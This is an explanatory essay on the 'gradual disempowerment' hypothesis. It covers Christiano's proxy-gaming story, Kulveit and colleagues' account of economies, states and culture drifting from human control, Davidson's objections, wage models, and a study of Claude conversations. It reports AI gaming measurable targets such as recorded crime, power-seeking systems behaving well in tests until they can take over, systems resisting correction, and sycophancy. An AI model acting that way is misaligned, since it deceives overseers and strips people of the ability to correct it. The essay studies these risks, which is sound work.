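# Gradual disempowerment: whether many competing AI systems could erode human influence without a single failure

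## The two accounts of losing control without a takeover

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could slowly, and in effect irreversibly, lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the work and decisions that now need them. It doesn't require a sudden AI takeover. The hypothesis has two main statements. *What failure looks like*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), describes a "slow-rolling catastrophe" that begins when machines become very good at hitting measurable targets. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), makes a broader case for the hypothesis under its current name.

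Both accounts set aside a more familiar scenario, in which a powerful AI system hides goals its developers never intended, waits until it can win, and then quickly gains a decisive advantage over humanity. That scenario requires power-seeking AI, which tries to gain influence for its own ends. It also requires a failure of AI alignment, which is the degree to which an AI system does what the people it serves want. Those people might be the developer, a paying customer or a whole electorate, and a system can be well aligned with one of them and badly aligned with another. A separate worry is power concentration, in which a few people gain most of the influence while the rest lose it, perhaps because obedient AI lets the few manage without anyone else's help. In the full version of gradual disempowerment, the few lose their influence too, and no AI has to plan it. The main dispute about the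 hypothesis is whether that could happen, or whether every plausible case turns out to be misaligned AI or power concentration.

### Getting what can be measured

Christiano starts from how people pursue goals. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and count which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because it gives no countable results soon enough to learn from. The helper has to understand why a given conversation would help. Trial and error therefore favours goals with quick, countable results, and organisations that care about harder things usually pursue a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal.

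Machine learning widens this gap because it does trial and error on an enormous scale, trying out huge numbers of strategies and keeping those that score well. The argument holds even if competition does not intensify. Firms, governments and people already pursue a mixture of goals, and those with measurable goals tend to do better and gain control of more resources. If AI makes measurable goals much easier to reach and helps less with the others, that tendency grows stronger. Human deliberation about the future, which now determines nearly all of society's direction, then loses influence to automated reasoning directed at other goals.

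The proxies then stop tracking what they stood for. Profit roughly tracks value to customers as long as the easiest way to earn it is to make something useful. But a strong enough search for profit also leads to manipulation, regulatory capture, and theft. Investors who want to do good with their returns end up with advisers who have learned to make them feel influential, whether or not they are.

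Some invented figures can illustrate Christiano's example of reported crime. Let C be the number of crimes in a city each year, r the share of them that reach police records, and R the number on record, so that R = r × C. Residents want C to fall, but the city sees only R. At the start, C is 10,000 and r is 0.5, so R is 5,000. Over the next year, ordinary policing brings C down to 9,000. Because r is unchanged, R falls in proportion, to 4,500, and so works as a proxy for C.

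Now suppose the city starts again from 10,000 crimes and hands patrol schedules, call handling and complaint forms to an AI system that it has trained to lower R. The system tries thousands of small changes. Longer forms and slower call-backs lower R within weeks, whereas preventing burglaries takes years. After a while r is 0.2 and C has risen to 11,000, so R is 2,200. Recorded crime has fallen by 56 per cent even though actual crime has risen by 10 per cent.

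Someone eventually notices, and the city adds a yearly survey of victims and retrains the system to lower the survey's estimate instead. Christiano expects repairs like this to work at first. But the survey has its own version of r, the share of victims who answer truthfully, and the system can learn what makes people say that nothing happened to them. Later, finding a measure that still tracks C becomes too complicated for human analysts, so the city hands that job to automated trial and error as well, and judges the result by another score. By the end, large-scale attempts at repair meet the combined resistance of millions of systems, each pursuing something simple.

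A milder version of this happened in American police departments. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Sam Clarke (2020) gives the example of CompStat, a system that tracks crime and police activity and influences officers' pay and promotion. Cities became much safer at first, but then officers began to under-record crime. In one year in New York, recorded crime was down 80 per cent, while officers in interviews put the real fall at about 40 per cent. If both numbers are right, the ratio of recorded to actual crime had dropped to a third of its earlier level. The numbers come from a podcast, so the exact ratio deserves little weight, and crime fell on either figure. The misreporting was also discovered, which Clarke expects to be harder with machine learning systems because their workings are difficult to interpret. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied under the post that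 such systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing officers one at a time should change little. He agreed that a single system replacing a whole institution would probably be harder to interpret than the institution.

In the last step of Christiano's story, there is never a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really do get richer for a while. Many have a vague sense that something is off, and populist movements push for reform without knowing what to reform. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree, because the aims AI systems serve may look no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Human values end up as one fairly weak force among the many that decide the future.

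Part two of the essay concerns power-seeking AI. Training keeps whatever behaviour performs well, and a system seeking influence will perform well to gain more responsibility. This makes it hard to distinguish from an honest system in tests. It goes on behaving well until a war, a cyberattack or some other shock sets off a chain of automation failures from which society cannot recover. At that point it no longer has a reason to cooperate. The scenario in part one could lead directly to this one, because automated systems would by then run institutions that people no longer understand. Christiano sees no clear line between a system whose proxy has broken down and one that is no longer pursuing the proxy at all.

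Both parts describe what happens if intent alignment remains unsolved, meaning developers cannot build AI that tries to do what its operators want. In a later exchange under Richard Ngo's *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021), Christiano said he thought alignment techniques would most likely succeed. The story also assumes that AI progress is slow enough for many organisations to deploy AI widely. If progress were much faster, he expected something closer to the familiar takeover.

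### Early objections

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), objected that the story does not fit what economists know about hiring agents. An agent who knows more than the employer can extract extra pay or deliver less than the employer wanted. Hanson expects these losses to grow roughly in proportion to the amount of work and the value it produces. Economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find only modest losses. In Hanson's example, a twelve-year-old monarch is not obviously worse off for having cleverer ministers to choose from.

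*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), a reply written with Tom Davidson, points out that these models rarely cover agents more intelligent than their employers, and that their results are sensitive to the assumptions. The literature may therefore provide little evidence for or against Christiano's case. Hanson's own list of things that make agents hard to manage includes hidden actions, noisy information about outcomes, and agents who can easily coordinate. In Christiano's story, the first two get steadily worse. Still, Hanson is right that intelligence alone does not produce the result. Christiano's story also requires the employer to lose sight of what the agent is doing.

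Ngo doubted that the systems in part one could do what the story describes. He argued that extorting people without getting caught, or keeping surveys from revealing police failures, takes general reasoning over long periods. An AI capable of that should also be able to learn vague goals, much as people do from a few words of instruction. Ngo had taken part one to be about AI that is "narrow" (handles only one kind of task) and "non-agentic" (does not plan towards goals). Christiano answered that he had claimed neither. He said that the systems understand the world well, but their developers work by trial and error, choosing between systems by their results without understanding what goes on inside.

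A commenter who had made the same mistake corrected it in *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*. The AI is equally general and goal-directed in both parts, but it learns to produce high scores in part one and to seek influence in part two. Human ratings do not obviously fix part one, since a system can learn to do whatever raters will approve of. On this reading, the AI in part one is misaligned with the people who deploy it, and the ending counts as an AI takeover even without a visible coup.

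Ngo and Christiano still disagreed about how much more thorough evaluation after deployment would be than the feedback used in training. Training feedback has to be quick and easy to collect, because developers need so much of it. Evaluation after deployment can take far more work, and Ngo imagined whole academic disciplines spending years on it. In the crime example, a system trained on monthly records would have had no practice at fooling a team of criminologists. Christiano thought the gap would be smaller, because developers would also train on measures that take more time and effort to collect. He considered 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans a realistic data set. Both were reasoning about how future systems would generalise from their training, which Christiano called a wide open empirical question.

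Even if part one is plausible, it might describe only a worse version of today's institutional failures. Christiano compares its early stages to corporate lobbying, and *What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion* (2020) lists as an open question how much of this decline is already under way. Clarke notes that the AI systems in part one do not directly cause human extinction. The outcome is an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's potential, only if people cannot later reverse it.

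Clarke suggests several reasons why they might not. Organisations that hold back lose to those that do not, especially if the alignment tax (the extra cost or loss of performance from using an aligned AI instead of an unaligned one) is high. Those who profit from the systems lobby to keep them. Favourable statistics leave real doubt about whether anything is wrong. People lose the skills they would need to take the work back, and the systems themselves may resist correction. Clarke's closest precedent is the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and tools, and each tribe had good reason to, since tribes without guns suffered badly in the Musket Wars. Together they lost control of the country. But the British finished the process with confiscation and war, so the case is better evidence that a loss of control can begin gradually than that it can be completed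 that way.

It is also unsettled how bad the end state would be. Clarke lists possibilities ranging from slow extinction to a world much better than today's but far short of what it could have been. Clarke thinks Christiano had in mind a future that is better than the present but only partly shaped by human values. Ngo asked why people in that position could not keep working on alignment and replace the faulty systems later. Christiano answered that change may by then be so fast that they have little time, and that an attempt to replace the systems could fail. The claim that the risk is existential depends on that answer, but the 2019 essay offers little support for it.

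### The 2025 argument

Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" for societies as well as machines. Societal alignment, in this sense, is the degree to which an economy, state or culture produces what people want. They make six claims:

1. Large societal systems, such as governments and economies, currently produce outcomes that broadly satisfy human preferences, but nothing in their nature guarantees this.
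2. Deliberate human action keeps them aligned, and so does their reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If AI reduces that reliance, both influences weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can worsen it elsewhere. Economic power can buy policy, for instance, and policy can create more economic power.
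6. Growing misalignment across these systems would probably leave people unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and possibly unable to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Explicit control is deliberate steering of a societal system, for example by voting, striking, boycotting or regulating. Implicit alignment is a system's tendency to serve human interests because it needs human work, thought and cooperation to function. For example, an employer may keep staff fed, trained and reasonably healthy because the business would otherwise stop, without anyone steering it to do so. Explicit control often depends on the same need, since a strike has no force against an employer who can do without the strikers. But a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, so the third claim needs a separate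 argument for politics, which Kulveit and colleagues base on what governments need from their citizens.

"Gradual Disempowerment" concedes that implicit alignment is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it. The paper's historical evidence is indirect. Governments and movements have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but they all still relied on people, and systems that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. This suggests a limit to how badly a society can treat its members, though people may live far below a decent standard before that limit is reached. AI that replaced soldiers, officials and workers could remove the limit.

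Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but their share of influence shrinks. The labour share, the fraction of national income paid for work, might fall towards zero while people live comfortably on investments or state payments. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. Kulveit and colleagues regard the relative form as an enormous loss in itself, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards ends it chose. As Clarke reads it, Christiano's part one ends close to relative disempowerment. The threat to survival in the sixth claim requires absolute disempowerment, so it needs a further argument that prosperity would not last once people had lost their influence.

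The two accounts overlap at the fourth claim, which is close to Christiano's point about proxies. In Christiano's account, the trouble starts with AI that pursues the wrong targets, whereas Kulveit and colleagues hold that societies can drift "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals". Clarke had already worried in a 2020 footnote that part one might happen even with intent alignment solved, but left the question for later.

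In the invented city, that would mean an AI system that does exactly what the mayor asks and reduces actual crime. But the department would no longer need residents willing to come forward as witnesses, or officers who might refuse an order, so residents would have less influence over it.

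## Whether people keep economic power when their work is no longer needed

Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a cup of coffee. Farmers, hauliers and baristas supply it because they are paid to, and the customer can buy it because the customer also does work that someone wants. In the US figures they cite, pay for work accounts for about 60 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) and consumer spending for about 70 per cent. People provide much of the supply and most of the demand, so the economy broadly serves them without anyone planning it.

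Earlier machines took over single tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to tasks the machines could not do. A calculator, for example, still needed someone to decide what to calculate. AI that can also make such decisions leaves workers with fewer tasks to move to. If it replaces them in nearly all tasks, employers stop paying them, and most households lose the income they spend unless there is redistribution on a scale nobody has yet attempted. Producers then cater to whoever still has money. Investment also shifts toward serving those buyers, especially if firms let AI systems choose projects and suppliers.

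Kulveit and colleagues name four pressures that push firms to replace human workers with AI. Once AI decides faster and better than people, companies that insist on close human oversight lose ground to competitors. AI is also easier to scale, since copying a trained system takes only computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Governance gaps add to AI's advantage, because employers owe people minimum wages, safety standards and social contributions, and owe almost nothing comparable for AI. Finally, people and firms that expect automation invest less in human skills, which makes workers easier to replace. A legislature could narrow the governance gap by taxing AI work as it taxes human work, but the other three pressures would remain.

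Such an economy might not need human customers. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described this possibility in 2023 as a "production web", in which automated firms trade mostly with each other. For example, a mining company could sell metal to a chip maker, which sells chips to a data centre, which sells planning services back to the mining company. GDP could grow quickly while the firms made little that anyone can eat or live in. But this works only if the firms keep reinvesting what they earn. If human shareholders take out the profits and spend them, human demand returns.

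Kulveit and colleagues think relative disempowerment could then become absolute. AI-run firms might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even while entertainment cost almost nothing. Once people made up a small part of the market, producers might also abandon supply chains that serve only them. Both outcomes require people to be poor compared with the firms bidding against them, which a fall in wages alone does not ensure.

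### Why wages can rise before they collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can do. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by the computing power a machine needs to perform them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. New jobs don't add new tasks, because the tasks are so basic that any job is a combination of them. Prompt engineering, for instance, combines older abilities such as deciding what one wants, writing it down and judging the result.

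In the model, the economy needs every task done, so the scarcest tasks limit how much the others can produce. Automation increases output, which raises the value of the tasks that only people can do. But it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which pushes wages down. Building more machines helps workers, because the machines are of little use unless people do the remaining tasks.

Let Φ be the share of tasks machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Workers stay scarce, and earn more than an equivalent unit of capital, as long as Φ is below K/(K + L). Above that threshold, there are too few machines to do all the tasks they could do, so people do some of them too, and a worker earns no more than a machine that could do the same job. Korinek and Suh's simulations start with K at 4.6, L at 1 and Φ at about 0.61, so the threshold is 4.6/5.6, or 0.82. If capital stayed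 fixed, the wage in their formula would fall from 1.40 to 0.50 as Φ rose from 0.61 to 0.82. With ten times as much capital, the threshold would be 0.98. Wages therefore depend on how fast capital grows compared with automation.

In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do every task after 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first, because investment keeps up with automation, and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks but a long tail of harder ones remains, and wages collapse and then start to recover around year nine. In the "business-as-usual" scenario, machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year and never take over all of them. Output grows by about 2 per cent a year, and wages keep rising almost as fast.

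The result depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can be, which Korinek and Suh assume in some scenarios and drop in others. They also show that wages could keep growing if a society reserved enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest, even when machines could do them. But the model can tell us little about power, because a single representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so it still gets richer when wages collapse.

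### Davidson's objection

Tom Davidson raises the main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people will stop earning wages but denies that they will lose economic power as a group, because by default some of them will still own the capital, which will earn a great deal. If AI systems receive no wages, all income is capital income and goes to human owners. These owners don't need to be skilled investors, because they can have highly capable AI invest for them.

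Even if AI systems earned wages, Davidson expects that competition among them could push their pay down to subsistence, roughly the cost of keeping them running, because more computing power means more AI workers. Income from capital would then far exceed their wages. If their pay stayed above subsistence, governments could tax it at more than 50 per cent and give the proceeds to people. He also sees no reason why competition would turn AI systems into owners. A person can compete by telling an AI to make as much money as possible, without checking on it, and still own what it makes.

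Davidson agrees that these forces point strongly towards concentration, since only a small fraction of people own much capital. The degree of concentration depends partly on whether rich and poor earn the same returns. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, discusses Thomas Piketty's argument that large fortunes grow faster because the rich save more and can hire better managers. From 1980 to 2010, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones. The blog Astral Codex Ten summarises an argument that equally good AI advisers would remove the advantage of better managers, so everyone's capital would grow at the same rate and today's inequality would become permanent, with people who started with nothing still owning nothing.

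As one remedy, Davidson suggests that the state could tax AI, give everyone a sum of money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income that did not depend on a new round of redistribution each year, though it would still depend on the state enforcing the original rules, including people's ownership of their investments.

### Why owners might still lose their share

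The landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power, and lost its dominance within one or two centuries. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that human owners could lose theirs in a similar way in an economy run by AI. The aristocracy's farmland did not automatically give it a share in the factories and railways that produced the new wealth. Much of the growth in such periods happens in new companies that outsiders can't easily buy into, so today's owners might miss it even if they tried to invest in everything. Many of those companies also need little outside money, because they can start small and reinvest what they earn.

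Landowners also could not charge industrialists the full value of a site, because they knew farming and had little idea what a factory would earn there. Similarly, Millidge expects that even if people own all the capital at the start, AI systems doing unfamiliar work will keep some of the value they create and invest it. If newcomers capture even 1 per cent of the value in each round of growth, the original owners' share shrinks geometrically.

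The speed of that decline depends on how much of the new wealth goes to newcomers. Suppose that in each round the economy doubles, newcomers take 1 per cent of the new wealth, and existing owners divide the rest in proportion to what they hold. The original owners' share then falls by half a per cent per doubling and takes about 138 doublings to halve. If newcomers take 50 per cent, the share falls by a quarter per doubling, to 42 per cent of its starting level after three. At the 18 per cent annual growth that Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario eventually reaches, three doublings take about twelve years. Millidge thinks incumbents probably capture less than half of new value today, so the 50 per cent case is the relevant one if AI systems can keep what they earn.

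The industrialists who overtook the aristocracy were also people, so their rise shows only that one group of human owners can lose to another. It does not establish that all people could lose their share of the economy to AI systems. For that to happen, AI systems would need to own property or control it in practice. Millidge sees little direct economic incentive to build AI that acts independently of human wishes, though he thinks it might come about by mistake, through hostile developers, or through a slow increase in autonomy. He also expects most people to live much better during the transition, even as their share of the economy shrinks.

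Jan Kulveit, replying under Davidson's post, pointed to Millidge's argument about indexing and added that property and taxation both rely on the state. Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state, so he did not see what would change. Another commenter, writing on Kulveit's behalf, explained what could change: a worker who is robbed of their savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. This seems right, since the legal basis of property may stay the same while people have much more to lose if it fails. Whether governments would keep protecting owners who contribute no labour depends on what governments need from them.

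Davidson replied that people would not be limited to index funds. AI could invest for them much as venture capitalists do now, and he thought this would fail only if the AI was badly misaligned with the people whose money it managed. The commenter objected that most Americans and Canadians at the time had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic, with or without an AI adviser. A third participant answered that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. If so, the rules favour the few people with access, and economic power again becomes concentrated.

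Kulveit also replied that income can belong to someone who has little say over it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King no longer decides what it collects or how the money is spent. Millidge similarly argues that shareholders have limited control over managers, who know the business better and care more about any single decision. AI managers would be faster and harder to follow, so owners could lose practical control well before they lost legal ownership.

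### Three ways to divide the same output

An example with invented figures shows how these possibilities differ. Suppose an economy of 100 people produces 100 units of output, with 60 going to wages and 40 to capital. Everyone earns the same wage, and ten people own all the capital. The ten owners receive 46 units in total, and the other ninety people receive 54. After automation, output is 300 units, net of the cost of running the machines, and no one earns a wage.

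| Case | People's income | AI systems' income | Who directs the money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) People own all capital | 300 | 0 | The ten owners | Power concentration |
| (b) AI systems earn 200, taxed at 50% | 200 | 100 | People and AI systems | Relative disempowerment |
| (c) People own everything on paper | 300 | 0 | AI managers | Relative disempowerment, hidden by the accounts |

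In case (a), people as a group are three times richer, but the ninety have nothing unless the owners or the state give them something. Davidson expects this outcome if there is no redistribution, assuming that property rights hold and the AI still works for its owners.

Case (b) assumes that AI systems can own what they earn and that the state can both tax them and pass the money on. If the state divides the 100 in tax equally among people, the ninety receive 90, which is more than they had before automation, but they depend on the state for all of it. People's share of total income has fallen from 100 per cent to two-thirds, and it may keep falling. For example, if people reinvest 40 of their 200 and AI systems reinvest their whole 100, AI systems will own 71 per cent of the new capital.

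In case (c), the managers might pay out 120 and reinvest 180 in projects of their own choosing. People would have more to spend than before, but they would direct only 40 per cent of output. This assumes that owners cannot effectively supervise or replace the managers. Davidson's investor, who never checks on the AI, could be in case (a) or case (c), depending on whether the AI is acting for its owner, and income statistics would look the same in both cases.

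### What the evidence shows so far

The labour share of income in the United States has stayed near 60 per cent for more than a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Their sources date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures cannot reflect later AI systems. This stability is good evidence that earlier automation left a large role for workers, but weaker evidence about machines that could do nearly everything. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, machines can do 61 per cent of tasks at the start, and workers still receive about 66 per cent of income.

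A sharp fall in the labour share would show that income was moving away from workers, but not who had gained power, since workers earn nothing in any of the three cases above. A fall in consumer spending as a share of GDP would also be ambiguous. It could happen because AI-run firms were trading with one another, or because human owners had decided to build more data centres.

For *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) and their team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) interviewed AI leaders, managers and some workers at more than 20 companies between 2023 and 2025. The companies were mostly large, established firms in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. Where they used generative AI, employees tended to move from doing a task to supervising it. Doctors edited draft replies to patients, and lawyers reviewed what a system had found in a pile of contracts.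 The companies targeted particular tasks rather than trying to automate whole jobs. One insurer collected more than 300 ideas for using AI in 2023 and chose about 30 to implement.

The study found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs require. Some tools let novices do work that once took experience, while others needed experts to check their output. Some software teams said they could finish a week's work in a fraction of the time, which might mean fewer staff. Others used the time they saved to work through a backlog. One financial company worried that employees were collaborating less because they could ask the AI instead of a colleague.

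Armstrong and Shah often spoke to managers rather than the staff whose work had changed, and they did not try to measure effects on the whole economy. Companies began discussing AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, only near the end of the research. At that stage, Armstrong and Shah saw agents as an incremental step from older office automation, with people still handling the difficult cases. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy cites a 2026 working paper in which eight in ten senior executives reported no effect from AI on their organisation's employment or productivity. That counts against a rapid collapse already being under way, but it does little to rule out a later one, because wages in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario also hold up at first.

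Workers who move into supervision could remain influential if the company cannot run without their judgement. But if one employee can oversee work that used to take ten, the company can cut nine jobs and still have human oversight. Armstrong and Shah's interviews show that the role is changing, but not how many people will be needed to fill it.

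## How states and culture could stop depending on people

Anyone who lives on investments or state payments relies on a government to keep protecting them. Governments protect their citizens partly because they need them, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could end that need. They make a similar argument about culture, which has always depended on people to pass it on.

### What governments need from their citizens

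Governments need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and carry out the law. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that these needs helped make states more responsive. A state that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to offer schooling and political rights in return. Kulveit and colleagues think this applies to autocracies too. They credit investment in education and the rule of law with helping South Korea and Taiwan become democracies two generations later.

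A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work collects more when they are healthy and well trained. If AI systems produce most of the output, the government can tax the profits from those systems instead, and spending on schools no longer raises its revenue.

A government that relies on soldiers and police can't badly mistreat the groups they come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse an order, such as one to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons would weaken both limits, and AI surveillance might let a government break up a protest before it grew.

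A benefits officer can overlook a missed deadline, and a judge can read a harsh law narrowly. An AI system that applied every rule as written would remove that discretion. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, they could become so complex that nobody could challenge a decision without an AI's help.

States have strong reasons to automate. A country that keeps people in charge of defence or planning may fall behind its rivals, and AI administrators would be fast and cheap. They would also never build a power base or object on grounds of conscience. Rulers would find this attractive, but everyone else would lose the protection of having officials who can resist a ruler.

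Citizens might welcome the early effects, such as less crime and quicker services. They would still have the vote, but a vote only matters if those in power accept the result. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government which needs little from its citizens loses less by ignoring them or cutting back their liberties. In the extreme case, the state would pursue its own survival and treat human involvement as a security risk. This argument concerns what a government could do without serious consequences, but elected politicians may keep respecting voters out of habit or conviction. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how long that would last.

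The argument's main historical evidence is rentier states. They rely largely on outside income such as oil revenue, so they depend less on taxing their people. Citizens then take less part in politics, and the government can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal.

The comparison with oil states understates the possible change in one respect, since an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials. It is weaker in other respects. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one while continuing to tax its citizens heavily. Outside income may therefore do more to keep an unaccountable government in place than to corrupt an accountable one. Oil states also have human rulers, who often do very well, so they are evidence that most people can lose influence over a state, which is power concentration, but not that everyone can.

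### Whether rulers would keep their own power

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that ordinary citizens could lose power, but he can't see how the people in formal command would. He expects a few countries and companies to dominate, controlled by perhaps dozens of people. If their AI worked for them, it would warn them that they were about to lose power, and a group that small should be able to agree to stop. At worst, he suggests, they could sit in a bunker while their AI delegates competed, then collect the gains.

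Kulveit replied that formal power can become ceremonial, and again pointed to the British monarchy. He thinks the heads of large organisations often serve the organisation more than they control it. Whether that would be true of leaders with AI staff depends on whom the AI serves.

A commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and the American colonies revolted over taxes. After the French executed Louis XVI, British monarchs had good reason to give up their remaining power peacefully. The commenter concluded that the equivalent for AI would be violent takeovers in some countries followed by surrender in others, which is close to the familiar takeover scenario.

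The history supports part of each argument. Charles I ruled without Parliament for eleven years, then recalled it in 1640 because he needed money for a war. He was vulnerable to the people he depended on, much as Kulveit and colleagues would predict. But those people had their own aims and were willing to fight for them. A ruler who relied on AI for revenue and force would be vulnerable in the same way only if the AI, or an institution it served, had different aims from the ruler's. The monarchy shows that a ruler can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but in that case the power passed to other people.

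The same commenter also offered a less violent reason for the decline of kings. Most good writers were commoners, and aristocrats who read them sometimes came to agree that the aristocracy should have less power. If AI systems became the most engaging writers, they might persuade people that humans should have less power.

### Ideas that no longer need human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs and beliefs as variants that compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who hold them, as a good recipe or a way of settling disputes does, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Both kinds need people to carry them, which limits how harmful they can become, because a community that adopts a ruinous idea tends to lose out to others. The Shakers, for example, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and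 now have only a handful.

AI that can create, spread and select ideas would weaken this limit, since an idea could spread among machines regardless of its effect on people. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies, including Llama 3.1, would then adopt a similar persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading because they found it interesting, but it shows that AI models can pass on a cultural pattern nobody designed.

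AI could also make harmful ideas spread faster by testing many versions of a conspiracy theory or political message and keeping the most persuasive. Societies took decades to become wary of spam and addictive social media, and they might have much less time to adapt to these messages. In the milder outcome, human culture flourishes but has little influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which have new tools and wider audiences for their art but remain marginal in the states around them. In the worse outcome, AI sustains an ideology hostile to people that would otherwise have died out with its followers.

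Davidson agrees that the old limit would disappear and calls this one of the paper's best points. But people would still be the audience and, if they kept their wealth, the buyers. He expects people who consume harmful material to visibly struggle and lose status, and others to copy those who flourish.

Kulveit answered that culture forms what buyers want. He gave the example of anonymous accounts that influence right-wing American debate on Twitter and are run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money. He thought they even affected the views of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems producing culture, and that an idea that ruined Musk's judgement would also make him lose his influence. Another commenter pointed out that people already produce clickbait for money. Ownership gives little protection if the owners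 earn more by holding attention than by informing people.

Content that favours human interests might hold people's attention even if it were a small share of the total. The commenter who raised the history of kings suggested that the French court put up with Voltaire because no writer on its own side was as witty. AI would make witty writing easy to produce. Suppose AI systems produce ten million articles and videos a day, and groups that favour human interests fund only 1 per cent of them. That is still 100,000 a day, far more than anyone could get through. If these are as engaging as the rest, people can choose whichever they find more appealing. But people also have to find them, so much would depend on who controls search and recommendation systems. The argument also assumes that what appeals to people is reasonably good for them.

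### Evidence from conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on that last assumption. The study covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment". To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models classify and summarise the conversations.

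The models looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over personal decisions such as what to write to a partner. They rated each risk on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a check, more than 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of human ratings, which is a lenient test on such a short scale.

Severe risk of false beliefs, the most common of the three, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. They also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent, a user had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and later regretting it. These are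 probably underestimates, because people who regret something may never tell the chatbot.

Moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. False beliefs arose mostly because Claude agreed too readily with what users already thought. So the study offers more evidence of AI amplifying people's own ideas than of AI spreading new ones.

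In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the riskier ones received more approval than average. This counts against the view that buyers will reject what harms them, at least in the short run. But Davidson's account relies on people noticing over years who does well, which immediate ratings don't measure. The share of risky conversations in this set rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of user who leaves ratings may also have changed.

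The study measures effects on individuals, so its results don't directly show whether societies are losing control. Someone can have accurate beliefs, act on their own values and still have no say in how their country is run. Sharma and colleagues suggest one possible link between individual effects and loss of control by society, though they did not test it. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the people in those teams defer to AI about what matters, important work could drift away from human values.

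### How repairing one system can weaken another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can spread through the same connections that might let a healthy state correct a failing economy, or a healthy culture correct the state. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits for decades to influence laws and public attitudes. The researchers also argue that successfully fixing a problem can move it somewhere else, and their main example is redistribution.

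Redistribution could restore people's incomes but give the state new power over them, as the invented economy of 100 people shows. Suppose that before automation the state takes 30 per cent of everyone's income. It collects 30 units, of which 16.2 come from the ninety people who own no capital, so they could cost it more than half its revenue by refusing to work or pay. Suppose that after automation the state instead taxes AI systems and shares out the proceeds. The ninety are better off, but they no longer supply any of the revenue, so withdrawing their cooperation would not reduce it. If the state stopped the payments, they would have no income at all.

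Other remedies have similar drawbacks. A state that restricts harmful AI content gains power over what citizens see and hear. Giving voters more control over the state also gives AI more influence over it, to the extent that AI has shaped their opinions.

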